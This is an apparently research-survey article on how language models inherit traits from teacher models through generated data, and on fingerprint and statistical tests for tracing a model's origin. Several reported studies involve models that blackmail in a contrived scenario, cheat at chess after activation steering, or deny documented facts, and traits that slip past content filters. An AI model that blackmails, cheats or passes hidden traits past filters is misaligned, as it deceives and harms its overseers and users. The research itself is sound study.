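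A language model's preference for cats can have many sources, so an experiment that uses this trait needs a good control group. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a trait that no other source could have supplied. They built a small neural network with random weights and trained a language model on 50,000 examples to predict the network's outputs. Because the network's function is arbitrary, no web page or dataset contains it.

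The trained model then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers removed digits and task-related words from this text. A second copy of the original model, trained on the filtered text, could partly predict the random network's outputs. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the first model and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. Before training, the second copy had rarely given an answer in the right format.

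Convergence can't explain this result, but the training method was unusually favourable to inheritance. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. When it learned only from the text the teacher wrote, it learned the answer format but none of the function. A company that collects answers from a rival's chatbot usually gets only text.

Other traits did pass through text alone. One teacher had learned to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on a counting test. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%. In a variant that trained only part of each network, the student reached 59.8%.

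Dubiński and colleagues also used a vector to alter a teacher's activations so that it cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number lists, again with access to its probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the vector. The team presents these results as proof that such transfer is possible but does not estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

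### Passing a trait to a different family of models

The letter-counting skill did not pass to a model with different starting weights. NVIDIA's Nemotron, trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. Direct training on counting examples raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

Training on number lists can have a small effect across model families if there are enough lists. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

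Traits transfer much more readily through prose. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), teacher models wrote short answers to everyday requests under an instruction to favour a particular country, religion or politician. The researchers removed answers that a keyword filter or a judge model connected with the target. Student models from several other families, trained on the remaining answers, still came to name the target as their favourite, while students of teachers without the instruction almost never did.

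The remaining text probably still contained hints. In an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the same team acknowledged that its text kept some associations with the target and that the method was therefore not strictly subliminal. A commenter on the post showed Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand examples from each of five datasets and asked what each dataset promoted. It identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for the dataset that favoured Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan.

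Feng and colleagues looked for such hints in the Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word like "grace" or "reverence". They had a different judge model recheck a sample, and it rejected about half of the answers with these words but only 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with the new judge, low-rank students named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the original filter had missed many of these hints. They also cite a critique by Casademunt and colleagues, which attributes the transfer between families to subtle cues in meaning.

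The students' errors support the same explanation. Some students trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin, and some trained on the Catholicism data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. Students would confuse related ideas in this way if they were responding to the meaning of the text. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so one model's choice of words can lead another to the same subject.

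If this explanation is right, transfer between model families depends on what both models learned from human writing as well as on the teacher. Both would have learned that "reverence" goes with religion, and the teacher's text would have changed the student's preference through that association. This is still inheritance, since the students of neutral teachers did not acquire the preference.

### Swapping teachers in a commercial model's training

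In all of these experiments, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead investigated three traits that its own model, Gemini 3 Flash, already had after supervised fine-tuning:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: it doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
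- Blackmail: it resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The team needed a comparison model with different pretraining, different fine-tuning prompts and none of the three traits. It chose Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning data is public. Olmo 3 was an imperfect choice for blackmail, since it probably avoids blackmail only because it lacks the ability. The team then moved from one training process to the other in stages.

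1. It fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, with the answers that Olmo had originally learned from. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written those answers. A trait that survives this treatment probably comes from Gemini's pretraining, perhaps because the new data does not settle how the model should behave.
2. It kept the same base model and the same prompts but had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the answers. If a trait is missing after the first stage and present after the second, the answers must be responsible, because nothing else has changed.
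3. It mixed the two sets of answers in various ways to find out which ones mattered.

The student tended to show date confusion and blackmail when its teacher did. Both traits were present after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and largely absent after training on Olmo's. The team also tried answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the student's scores on these traits again tended to be higher when the teacher's were.

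However, students showed date confusion at a lower rate than their teachers and blackmail at a higher rate. A student can therefore show an inherited trait more often than its teacher, so an investigator who looks only for a teacher with the same or a higher rate could rule out the right model.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data. The team did not establish whether the rest came from Gemini's prompts or from the answers Gemini models give to them.

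So the model's three traits did not all have the same origin. The result also counts against subliminal learning as the explanation for date confusion and blackmail, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights.

### Replacing answers and deleting them

In the third stage, the team first mixed the two teachers' answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail appeared with fewer of them. The team then tested the 734 prompts out of 10,000 where either teacher's answer mentioned a date, to study date confusion, and the 540 where either answer involved role-play, to study blackmail.

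| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | The trait appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | The trait disappears |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | The trait stays |

Replacing the answers for 5 to 8% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts made almost no difference.

This is a problem for methods that trace a trait to its training data by deletion. Such methods usually estimate how a model would change if a few examples were missing, and treat the examples with the largest effect as the source. Write $Y(a, b)$ for the level of date confusion when the selected prompts have answers from $a$ and the rest have answers from $b$. Deletion and replacement then measure two different things:

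$$Y(\text{Gemini}, \text{Gemini}) - Y(\text{none}, \text{Gemini}) \approx 0$$

$$Y(\text{Gemini}, \text{Gemini}) - Y(\text{Olmo}, \text{Gemini}) > 0$$

After deletion, the student has no examples that deal with dates, but it still has more than 9,000 answers from a teacher that doubts dates, and it seems to learn from these how to respond to a document from 2026. After replacement, it has hundreds of examples of a different response. The first row of the table shows that Gemini's answers to the date prompts produce the trait even when Olmo's data supplies everything else. Someone who relied on deletion would wrongly conclude that the date answers did not matter, and perhaps that the teacher was not the source.

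This is an example of the overdetermination problem, because either the answers about dates or the remaining Gemini answers are enough to produce the trait. The team has not settled how the remaining answers produce it. They may contain milder signs of the trait that a filter misses, or the student model may learn from thousands of answers to imitate the kind of assistant that would write them all, including that assistant's other habits.

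Blackmail was harder to trace to particular training data, because almost every group of Gemini answers that the team added to Olmo's data made blackmail more common. Even the answers to just 89 prompts where one of the teachers had refused a request had this effect. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini tends to play along with fictional scenarios, and that a student which learns this tendency also plays along with the blackmail test.

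### The same experiment with open models

In July 2026, an interpretability researcher repeated parts of this work with open models so that others could check it without access to a company's training process. The teacher for negative emotion was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to sound distressed when criticized. The researcher had Gemma answer 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, then trained a Qwen base model on the answers.

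The Qwen student became more negative, though much less than Gemma. It also became more negative than a student of Llama 3.1 70B, so training on another model's answers does not by itself explain the change. Removing the 1,011 examples with any detectable negative emotion left an average score of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. A stricter filter, which removed almost twice as many, only lowered it to 0.63.

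Qwen might have learned from the answers that it was Gemma, and then behaved the way web text describes Google's models. To test this, the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names, and trained Qwen again on the rest. It no longer called itself Gemma but was just as negative, so the negativity did not depend on Qwen identifying as Gemma.

These results are consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher, because the models were different and the effect on Qwen was small. But the results show that researchers have to test each pair of models to learn whether a trait depends on the teacher.

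The second trait was political censorship. The researcher started with a Qwen model that denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The researcher had it answer the same 20,000 prompts, then removed the four examples that a classifier flagged as touching on sensitive Chinese topics. A small Llama base model trained on the remaining examples denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before training. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content in the answers may have caused this increase.

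For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in almost every test run. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in about 5% of test runs before training on Gemma's answers and about 26% afterwards (21 to 31% across three separate training runs). The Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers stayed at 0 to 1%, even though it engaged with the scenario. The same teacher and prompts can therefore pass a trait to one student but not another.

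The researcher then tried deletion and replacement on the role-play prompts, which made up 4.2% of the data.

| Treatment of the role-play prompts | Nemotron's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma's answers kept | 25.8% |
| Prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Answers replaced with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails | 8.7% |

This matches what happened with Gemini 3 Flash. No one has yet replicated the date confusion result, because none of the open teachers the researcher tried showed the trait.

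Replacement can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the new data may remove a trait just by teaching the student something that overrides it. In the censorship experiment, the researcher added 660 new prompts about China with honest answers from another model, and the share of denied facts fell from over 30% to about 5%. Those prompts were not in the original data, so they cannot have been the source of the censorship.

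To locate the source, researchers also need to show that the trait appears when they add the suspected answers to otherwise clean data. Google DeepMind did this for both date confusion and blackmail, which makes its case much stronger than removal alone would.

### From these experiments to a released model

Even Google DeepMind's experiment does not fully reconstruct how Gemini 3 Flash got its traits. The team swapped teachers on Olmo's prompts and found that this base model develops date confusion after training on a Gemini teacher's answers, but not much of it after training on another teacher's. Gemini 3 Flash also has the trait after its own fine-tuning, so together these results are good evidence of inheritance. The team left for future work the same swap on Gemini's own training prompts, which would compare the actual training data with a version in which another model had written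 the answers.

Google could run that experiment because it has the base model, the prompts and the answers. An outsider who suspects that one company's model learned a habit from another's usually has only the finished models. The outsider can train an open base model on the suspected teacher's answers and see whether the habit appears. If it does, those answers can produce the habit, at least in that base model. But the result would be the same if the first company had never used those answers and its model had picked up the habit from the web.

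If the habit does not appear in the newly trained model, that doesn't rule out the suspected teacher either. Gemma's tendency to blackmail passed to Nemotron but not to Qwen, and a preference for frogs passed between copies of Qwen2.5 only after researchers changed the training settings. Transfer can depend on the base model and the training settings, and an outsider rarely knows which ones the company used.

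## Models trained separately on the same data

Comparing models trained separately on the same data shows how much resemblance can arise without inheritance. Two studies of such models seem to conflict. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that these models can resemble each other as much as a fine-tuned model resembles its base. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found them hardly more alike than models trained on different text.

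### A fingerprint made of likely next words

Wu's team gave each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is" or the opening lines of a short program. For each prompt, they recorded the 20 tokens the model ranked most likely to come next, reading them from one of its last layers. These 250 lists are the model's fingerprint.

To compare models $a$ and $b$, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one of them, and averaged this ratio (the Jaccard overlap) over the prompts:

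$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{p} \frac{|F_a(p) \cap F_b(p)|}{|F_a(p) \cup F_b(p)|}$$

Here $F_a(p)$ is model $a$'s list for prompt $p$. Two lists of 20 tokens that share 13 together contain 27 different tokens, so their score is 13/27, or 0.48.

Some tokens appear on many lists whatever the prompt. To remove their effect, the team also compared $a$'s list for one prompt with $b$'s list for a different prompt, across 200 random mismatches, and subtracted the average overlap from the score.

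| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Overlap after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its own base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same model family | 36 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

The top two rows are based on only six pairs. The identical-data pairs all come from three sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The fine-tuned models are all distillations of DeepSeek-R1, and their overlaps with their bases before subtraction were 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. By contrast, Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.81 before subtraction. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a model much closer to its base than the 0.33 suggests, and closer than any of the separately trained Pythia models were to each other.

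But a score around 0.35 could come from either history, because even partly overlapping corpora can produce one. Before subtraction, GPT-2 and Meta's OPT scored 0.40, and OPT scored 0.34 to 0.37 with the Pythia models. By comparison, the three distillations averaged 0.39 with their bases. Wu and colleagues attribute the matches between separately trained models to documented links between their training corpora, and warn against treating a score alone as proof of a particular history.

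### The same corpus with different developers and designs

The Pythia models have the same developer, training settings and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as well as the same corpus, so Wu's team compared them with other models trained on the Pile. These scores are not directly comparable with those above because they come from the models' final outputs, where overlaps tend to be higher.

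| Pair | Main difference | Pairs | Overlap after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia models | Size | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project at the same organisation | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile | Recurrent network instead of a transformer | 6 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and Cerebras-GPT | Organisation, tokenizer and training recipe | 12 | 0.35 |
| No documented relationship | | 6 | 0.15 |

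The lower score for Cerebras-GPT may partly reflect its tokenizer, since two models can predict the same word but split it into different tokens. The order of the training text made no measurable difference. Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.463 before subtraction when they were trained on the same text in the same order, and 0.462 when one was trained on a de-duplicated version in another order.

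Two Pythia models already resembled each other after 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of training, with an overlap of 0.25 after subtraction. At that point the right answer was among a model's top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so the overlap could not come from shared factual knowledge.

Models trained separately on the same data probably behave alike because they learn the same word statistics. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained small models of three different designs on the same text. From training step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of them gave to words in new sentences correlated at 0.93 or more. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in such probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training corpus,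 and how close its meaning is to the context. Models learned the frequencies of single words first and those of longer sequences later. Since the corpus fixes these frequencies, models of any design can learn the same ones.

A high correlation can still hide large differences. Two models that know only word frequencies can correlate almost perfectly even if one of them is far more confident than the other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore measured the gap between the full probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ of two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

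$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{s} P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

where $s$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero only if the models agree exactly. They compared Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. These models grew alike while they learned word frequencies, moved apart between about steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again, except for the smallest ones.

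By the end of training, the models agreed well on common words and function words such as "the". On rare words, they disagreed more than they had before training. So shared data seems to produce agreement mainly on common wording, though some rare phrases, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", are exceptions.

### Models from the same run and from separate runs

Chang's team studied which harmful requests a model fails to refuse, a trait that appears only after post-training. They started from the models in Magnusson, Tai and colleagues' *DataDecide* (2025), which pretrained a model with a billion parameters (weights) on each of 25 "data recipes". A recipe is a corpus and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds.

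Chang's team gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. The team calls two models built on the same base "twins" because they share everything up to the safety training. Every model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times each, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. This gave each model a failure rate on every prompt, and the team correlated these rates between models.

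Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. A standard correction allows for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the measured correlation and $\rho_a$ is the reliability of model $a$'s rates, estimated by comparing one half of its answers with the other. In one group of twins, the measured correlation was 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.984.

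| What the two models share, besides safety training | Corrected correlation | How often a near-certain failure recurs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The last column shows, for prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, how often the other model did the same. The correlations for the three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. The team also labelled some answers from four models by hand, and twins again agreed more closely than models from separate runs.

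A model fails this reliably on about 22% of the prompts. Based on the recurrence figures, two models from the same run are therefore about 3.5 times as likely to share such a failure as two models whose failures are unrelated. But they are only 1.2 times as likely to share it as two models trained separately on the same data (75.0/60.9). By Bayes' rule, then, one shared failure hardly changes the odds between inheritance through weights and convergence.

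Many failures together are much more informative than one. Chang's team correctly matched all 75 models to their pretraining runs by comparing failure rates across all the prompts. Fifty random prompts were enough to find the right run 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was harder. The team got 24 out of 50 right, compared with about two expected from guessing.

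### Repeating a pretraining run

Twins share a pretraining seed, which fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. To test whether this explains their similarity, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. The starting weights were identical. But GPUs do not always do calculations in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences, and in a test of such repeats the weights differed from the first step.

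By the end of training, each repeat's weights were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. After safety training, failure rates correlated at 0.844 between models from the three same-seed runs, 0.814 between models from different seeds on the same recipe, and 0.985 between twins. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, produced no detectable increase in correlation.

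A developer who used the same corpus, code and seed would therefore still get a model with a different pattern of failures. In this setting, a correlation near 0.98 indicates that two models come from the same finished base model. This is consistent with the experiments on subliminal learning between language models, because the teacher and student there usually started from a pretrained model.

### How often a model fails, and on which prompts

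The data recipe mattered more for the overall failure rate, accounting for 49% of the variance between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for the remaining 19%.

These figures measure something different from the correlations. Write the failure rate of model $m$ on prompt $p$ as

$$v_{mp} = \bar{v}_m + d_{mp}$$

where $\bar{v}_m$ is the model's average over all prompts and $d_{mp}$ is the deviation from that average on one prompt. The 49% refers to differences in $\bar{v}_m$. A correlation ignores $\bar{v}_m$ and compares only the deviations, just as two students can both fail 30% of an exam while getting different questions wrong. A corpus can therefore make models more or less likely to fail without determining which prompts they fail on.

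The 49% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. It also depends on the judge model. The main judge misclassified many refusals as failures, and with a different judge the recipe's share was 23%. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, the recipe's share was 12%.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies conflict partly because they define "unrelated" differently. Wu's unrelated models differ in data, developer, size, tokenizer and post-training, and any of these could lower their overlap. Chang's differ only in their pretraining data and run. Still, Cerebras-GPT differs from Pythia in many of these respects, and the pair scores 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated pairs, so a shared corpus seems to matter a great deal for the fingerprint.

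The 25 data recipes also overlap, because Magnusson and colleagues made many of them by filtering or mixing the same few collections of text. One recipe is a corpus called Dolma, another is Dolma without Reddit, and three others blend Dolma with a second corpus. Two models trained on different recipes may therefore have many of the same pages in their training data.

One recipe kept the 3% of documents that a classifier rated as most educational. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 with one another across runs, but at 0.647 with models from other recipes. This gap of 0.146 is more than four times the average, which suggests that more distinctive data would have had a larger effect. But overlap between datasets is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because C4, a corpus filtered from a single web crawl in April 2019, shows a gap of only 0.010.

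Identical safety training is another reason for the high correlations. For one recipe, Chang's team replaced the safety examples with others from different public datasets and left the rest of post-training unchanged.

| Models compared | Same safety data | Different safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.558 |
| Same data recipe, separate runs | 0.811 | 0.470 |

Changing the safety data lowered the correlation between separate runs by 0.34, about ten times as much as changing the data recipe did. Much of the 0.811 correlation must therefore come from the shared safety training. The same is probably true of the 0.779 correlation between runs with different recipes, although the team did not repeat the test on those pairs.

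Almost all of the drop came from prompts in a collection that had also supplied some of the replaced training examples. Two models from the same run but with different safety data correlated at 0.390 on these prompts and at 0.821 on the others. Post-training thus seems to produce agreement mainly on the kinds of request it covers.

Some prompts are also harder to refuse than others, which makes any two models look more alike. Chang's team subtracted much of this effect for 1,212 prompts built from recurring parts. The correlation between separate runs on the same recipe then fell from 0.772 to 0.421, and the correlation between different recipes fell from 0.741 to 0.365. Twins still correlated at 0.946. Differences in prompt difficulty therefore account for much of the high baseline, but even after the subtraction, sharing a recipe raised the correlation by less than 0.06.

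The remaining difference may come from the traits themselves. Pretraining directly teaches models to predict the next word, whereas refusals depend heavily on later training. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither team measured both traits in the same models. Applying Wu's fingerprint to the DataDecide models would test it directly.

Other traits may depend on different stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment on 32 cognitive biases in which researchers swapped the fine-tuning data of models with different biases. It reports that the biases followed the base model more than the fine-tuning data. Researchers would need at least two training runs on the same corpus to separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of a particular run.

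### Choosing a comparison for each trait

A similarity score should be compared with a baseline for the same trait, taken from models trained separately on the same data. Models with different pretraining data reached a refusal correlation of almost 0.8 after identical safety training, so a score of 0.8 on that trait may be less impressive than it looks. A fingerprint overlap of 0.35 is a lower number, but it is about twice the usual figure for unrelated models.

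Baselines can differ sharply even between two measurements of the same mechanism. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) examines attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, in 67 open models. The parts of a document that received the most attention were largely the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.87 between each model and the consensus of the others. But the way a model divided its attention among its internal components, called heads, correlated at only 0.37 between different designs. A correlation of 0.8 would therefore be ordinary for the first measurement but unusually high for the second.

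The choice of comparison model also matters. Wu's team measured how often models chose the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher of the R1 distillations. A distilled Llama model agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the Llama base model, which suggests some influence from the teacher. But Qwen3-14B, which is not one of these distillations, agreed on 86%, so choosing the model with the highest agreement would have picked Qwen3-14B over the distilled Llama.

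For refusals, the ideal control is a model with the same pretraining data and post-training as the suspected student, but without the suspected teacher's outputs. If the post-training differs in other ways, the control's refusals may be less like the teacher's, which would make the student's resemblance to the teacher seem more significant than it is.

It is unclear how well the refusal figures apply to larger models. Chang's team repeated the comparison with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters. Separate runs on the same data correlated at 0.784 and 0.770, respectively, compared with 0.814 for models with a billion parameters, while twins stayed above 0.98. But the smaller models failed on most prompts, so the sizes are hard to compare. Fehlauer and colleagues studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and found that the larger ones converged faster late in training.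 If that trend continues, separately trained large models could agree more than these small ones do, and shared data would become a more likely explanation for a resemblance.

Testing this takes a lot of compute. Chang's team cites a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per model, but none of those models had learned to refuse. Chang's own models also skipped the reinforcement learning that commercial assistants usually receive. Models from the same run are much more alike than models from separate runs on the same data, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to other models. The specific values, 0.811 and 0.779, come from one family of small models with one kind of post-training. Even Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size with nearly the same post-training but its own pretraining, had an average correlation of only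 0.636 with the 150 models.

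## Tests based on the randomness of a training run

Some tests check whether a model matches the random choices made in another model's training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. Two developers may use exactly the same documents, but they make these random choices separately. If a model matches the random choices of someone else's run more closely than chance would explain, shared data cannot be the reason. These tests therefore don't need a baseline for how similar shared data makes two models.

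### Relabelling the hidden units

The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) use the order of a network's hidden units. A hidden unit is a small calculation inside a layer, with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. Which unit ends up in which position depends on the random starting weights.

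Suppose a layer of model A has three hidden units, which respond to dates, names and code, in that order. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in place, so a model fine-tuned from A keeps their order. A model trained separately on the same corpus may also develop these three kinds of unit, but all six possible orders are equally likely, so it would match A's order only one time in six.

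The general argument has four steps:

1. The developer of A draws the starting weights of every hidden unit in a layer from the same distribution, so any order of those units was equally likely.
2. Training treats all the units alike. Had they started in a different order, the same training would have produced the same network with its units in that different order.
3. Every order of the finished model's units was therefore equally likely too. If B is independent of A, knowing B's weights does not change this.
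4. The investigator measures how similar B is to A, and to $T$ copies of A with randomly reordered units. If the models are independent, the real A is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $T+1$ versions.

The p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between independent models, is then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{T+1}$$

where $k$ is the number of reordered copies that match B at least as well as the real A does. In the example, the real A matches its fine-tuned version in all three positions, and the other five orders match it in at most one. So $k = 0$ and $p = 1/6$. Three units can never give stronger evidence than that, but ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each such layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units.

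None of the steps depends on either model's training text or on how B's developer trained it. They do require A's training to treat all units alike, as standard methods do.

With 99 reordered copies, $p$ cannot fall below 0.01. To get smaller values without making millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in A with its most similar partner in B, using every unit once. They then calculate the rank correlation

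$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the position in B of the partner of A's unit $i$. If every unit has its partner in the same position, $r$ is 1. For independent models, the pairing is a random order and $r$ is close to 0. A standard formula converts $r$ into a p-value, and the team combines the p-values from all the layers.

They tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, or 210 pairs. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 pairs with common ancestry. In comparisons with Llama 2 7B, its descendants had p-values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, the smallest number the software could handle normally, while four unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. Llemma, one of the descendants, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also linked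 Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. Code Llama is descended from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the predictions of two of the unrelated models did.

Zhu's team also trained two models of the same design on the same corpus, but with different starting weights and data order. At four points in training, the p-values computed from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82, so the test correctly found no link. The two runs were short, at 18 billion tokens, but the proof also applies to longer runs.

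A similarity score without a p-value is easier to dispute. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that people argued about the number for days before seeing it next to the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. That range makes 0.927 look unusual, but it doesn't give the probability that two independent models would score that high.

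### Models with different designs

Anyone who copies a model can defeat the relabelling test by shuffling the copy's hidden units, which is easy and leaves the answers unchanged. The test also can't compare models with different designs. Zhu and colleagues developed a matching test for these cases. In Llama-style layers, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together. The matching test pairs the units of two models once by their gate values and once by their up values, then checks whether the two pairings agree.

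The matching test has not been proven valid. Two models that learned the same unit from shared data could match on both sets of values. In practice, the p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, and those for related pairs were close to zero. For the two models trained on the same corpus, the p-value fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.03 after 18 billion. Four measurements are too few to establish a trend, but a longer run would be a useful check.

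The team also tried to defeat the test using Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2. They replaced one layer at a time with a new layer trained from random weights to imitate the old one. The test still linked the new layers to Llama 2, although they contained none of its weights. A positive result can therefore come from copied weights or from close imitation of a model's internal calculations.

The matching test can also compare individual layers. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of the larger model. Zhu's team compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller model's 28. All 28 had a match, in the original order, so the team could tell which four blocks Meta had probably removed. Meta had also reduced the number of hidden units per block from 14,336 to 8,192, and the team could identify which ones it had probably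 kept.

### The order of the training data

These two tests need the weights of both models, which many companies keep private. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, instead look for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been written over but still shows traces of the earlier text. Similarly, later training examples partly overwrite what a model memorised from earlier ones, so the model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from later in its training.

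In the paper's setting, Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's model is a version of it. She takes a sample of her training passages and finds out how probable Bob's model considers each one. Her test statistic is

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\mu_B(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a passage, $t_i$ is its position in her training order, $\mu_B$ is the probability from Bob's model and $\rho$ is a rank correlation. The probability $\mu_0$ comes from an unrelated reference model and corrects for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others.

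If Bob's model has no connection to Alice's run, any order of her passages was equally likely, and the correlation should differ from zero only by chance. This holds even if Bob trained on all the same passages, because he would have shuffled them separately.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For $n$ passages, the strength of the evidence is

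$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.01 gives a $t$ of about 0.1 with 100 passages, which is too small to distinguish from chance, but a $t$ of about 10 with a million passages. An independent model would produce a $t$ that high less than once in $10^{22}$ tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia models and 12 of OLMo models. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for 25 of the Pythia versions and below $10^{-4}$ for all the OLMo versions. The other four Pythia versions were all small models. Three of them had also become much worse at predicting their original training text, so further training can hide a model's origin, but it also makes the model worse.

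A Pythia model trained on the same corpus in a different order gave p-values of 0.54 or more, so shared data alone did not produce a false positive. However, the test can link models that share only a data order. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of several sizes on each corpus in the same order, and these models match that order although none of them started from another's weights. Pythia-2.8b-deduped matched the order of a corpus other than the one in its documentation ($p \approx 10^{-60}$), which suggests that it was mislabelled.

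Alice needs her own training data in its original order, which few developers publish, and the ability to query Bob's model. The test can work without exact probabilities. Using one sampled next token for each of 3 million prompts, the team got a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. They estimated that testing a commercial model such as GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $179 in queries.

### When only text is available

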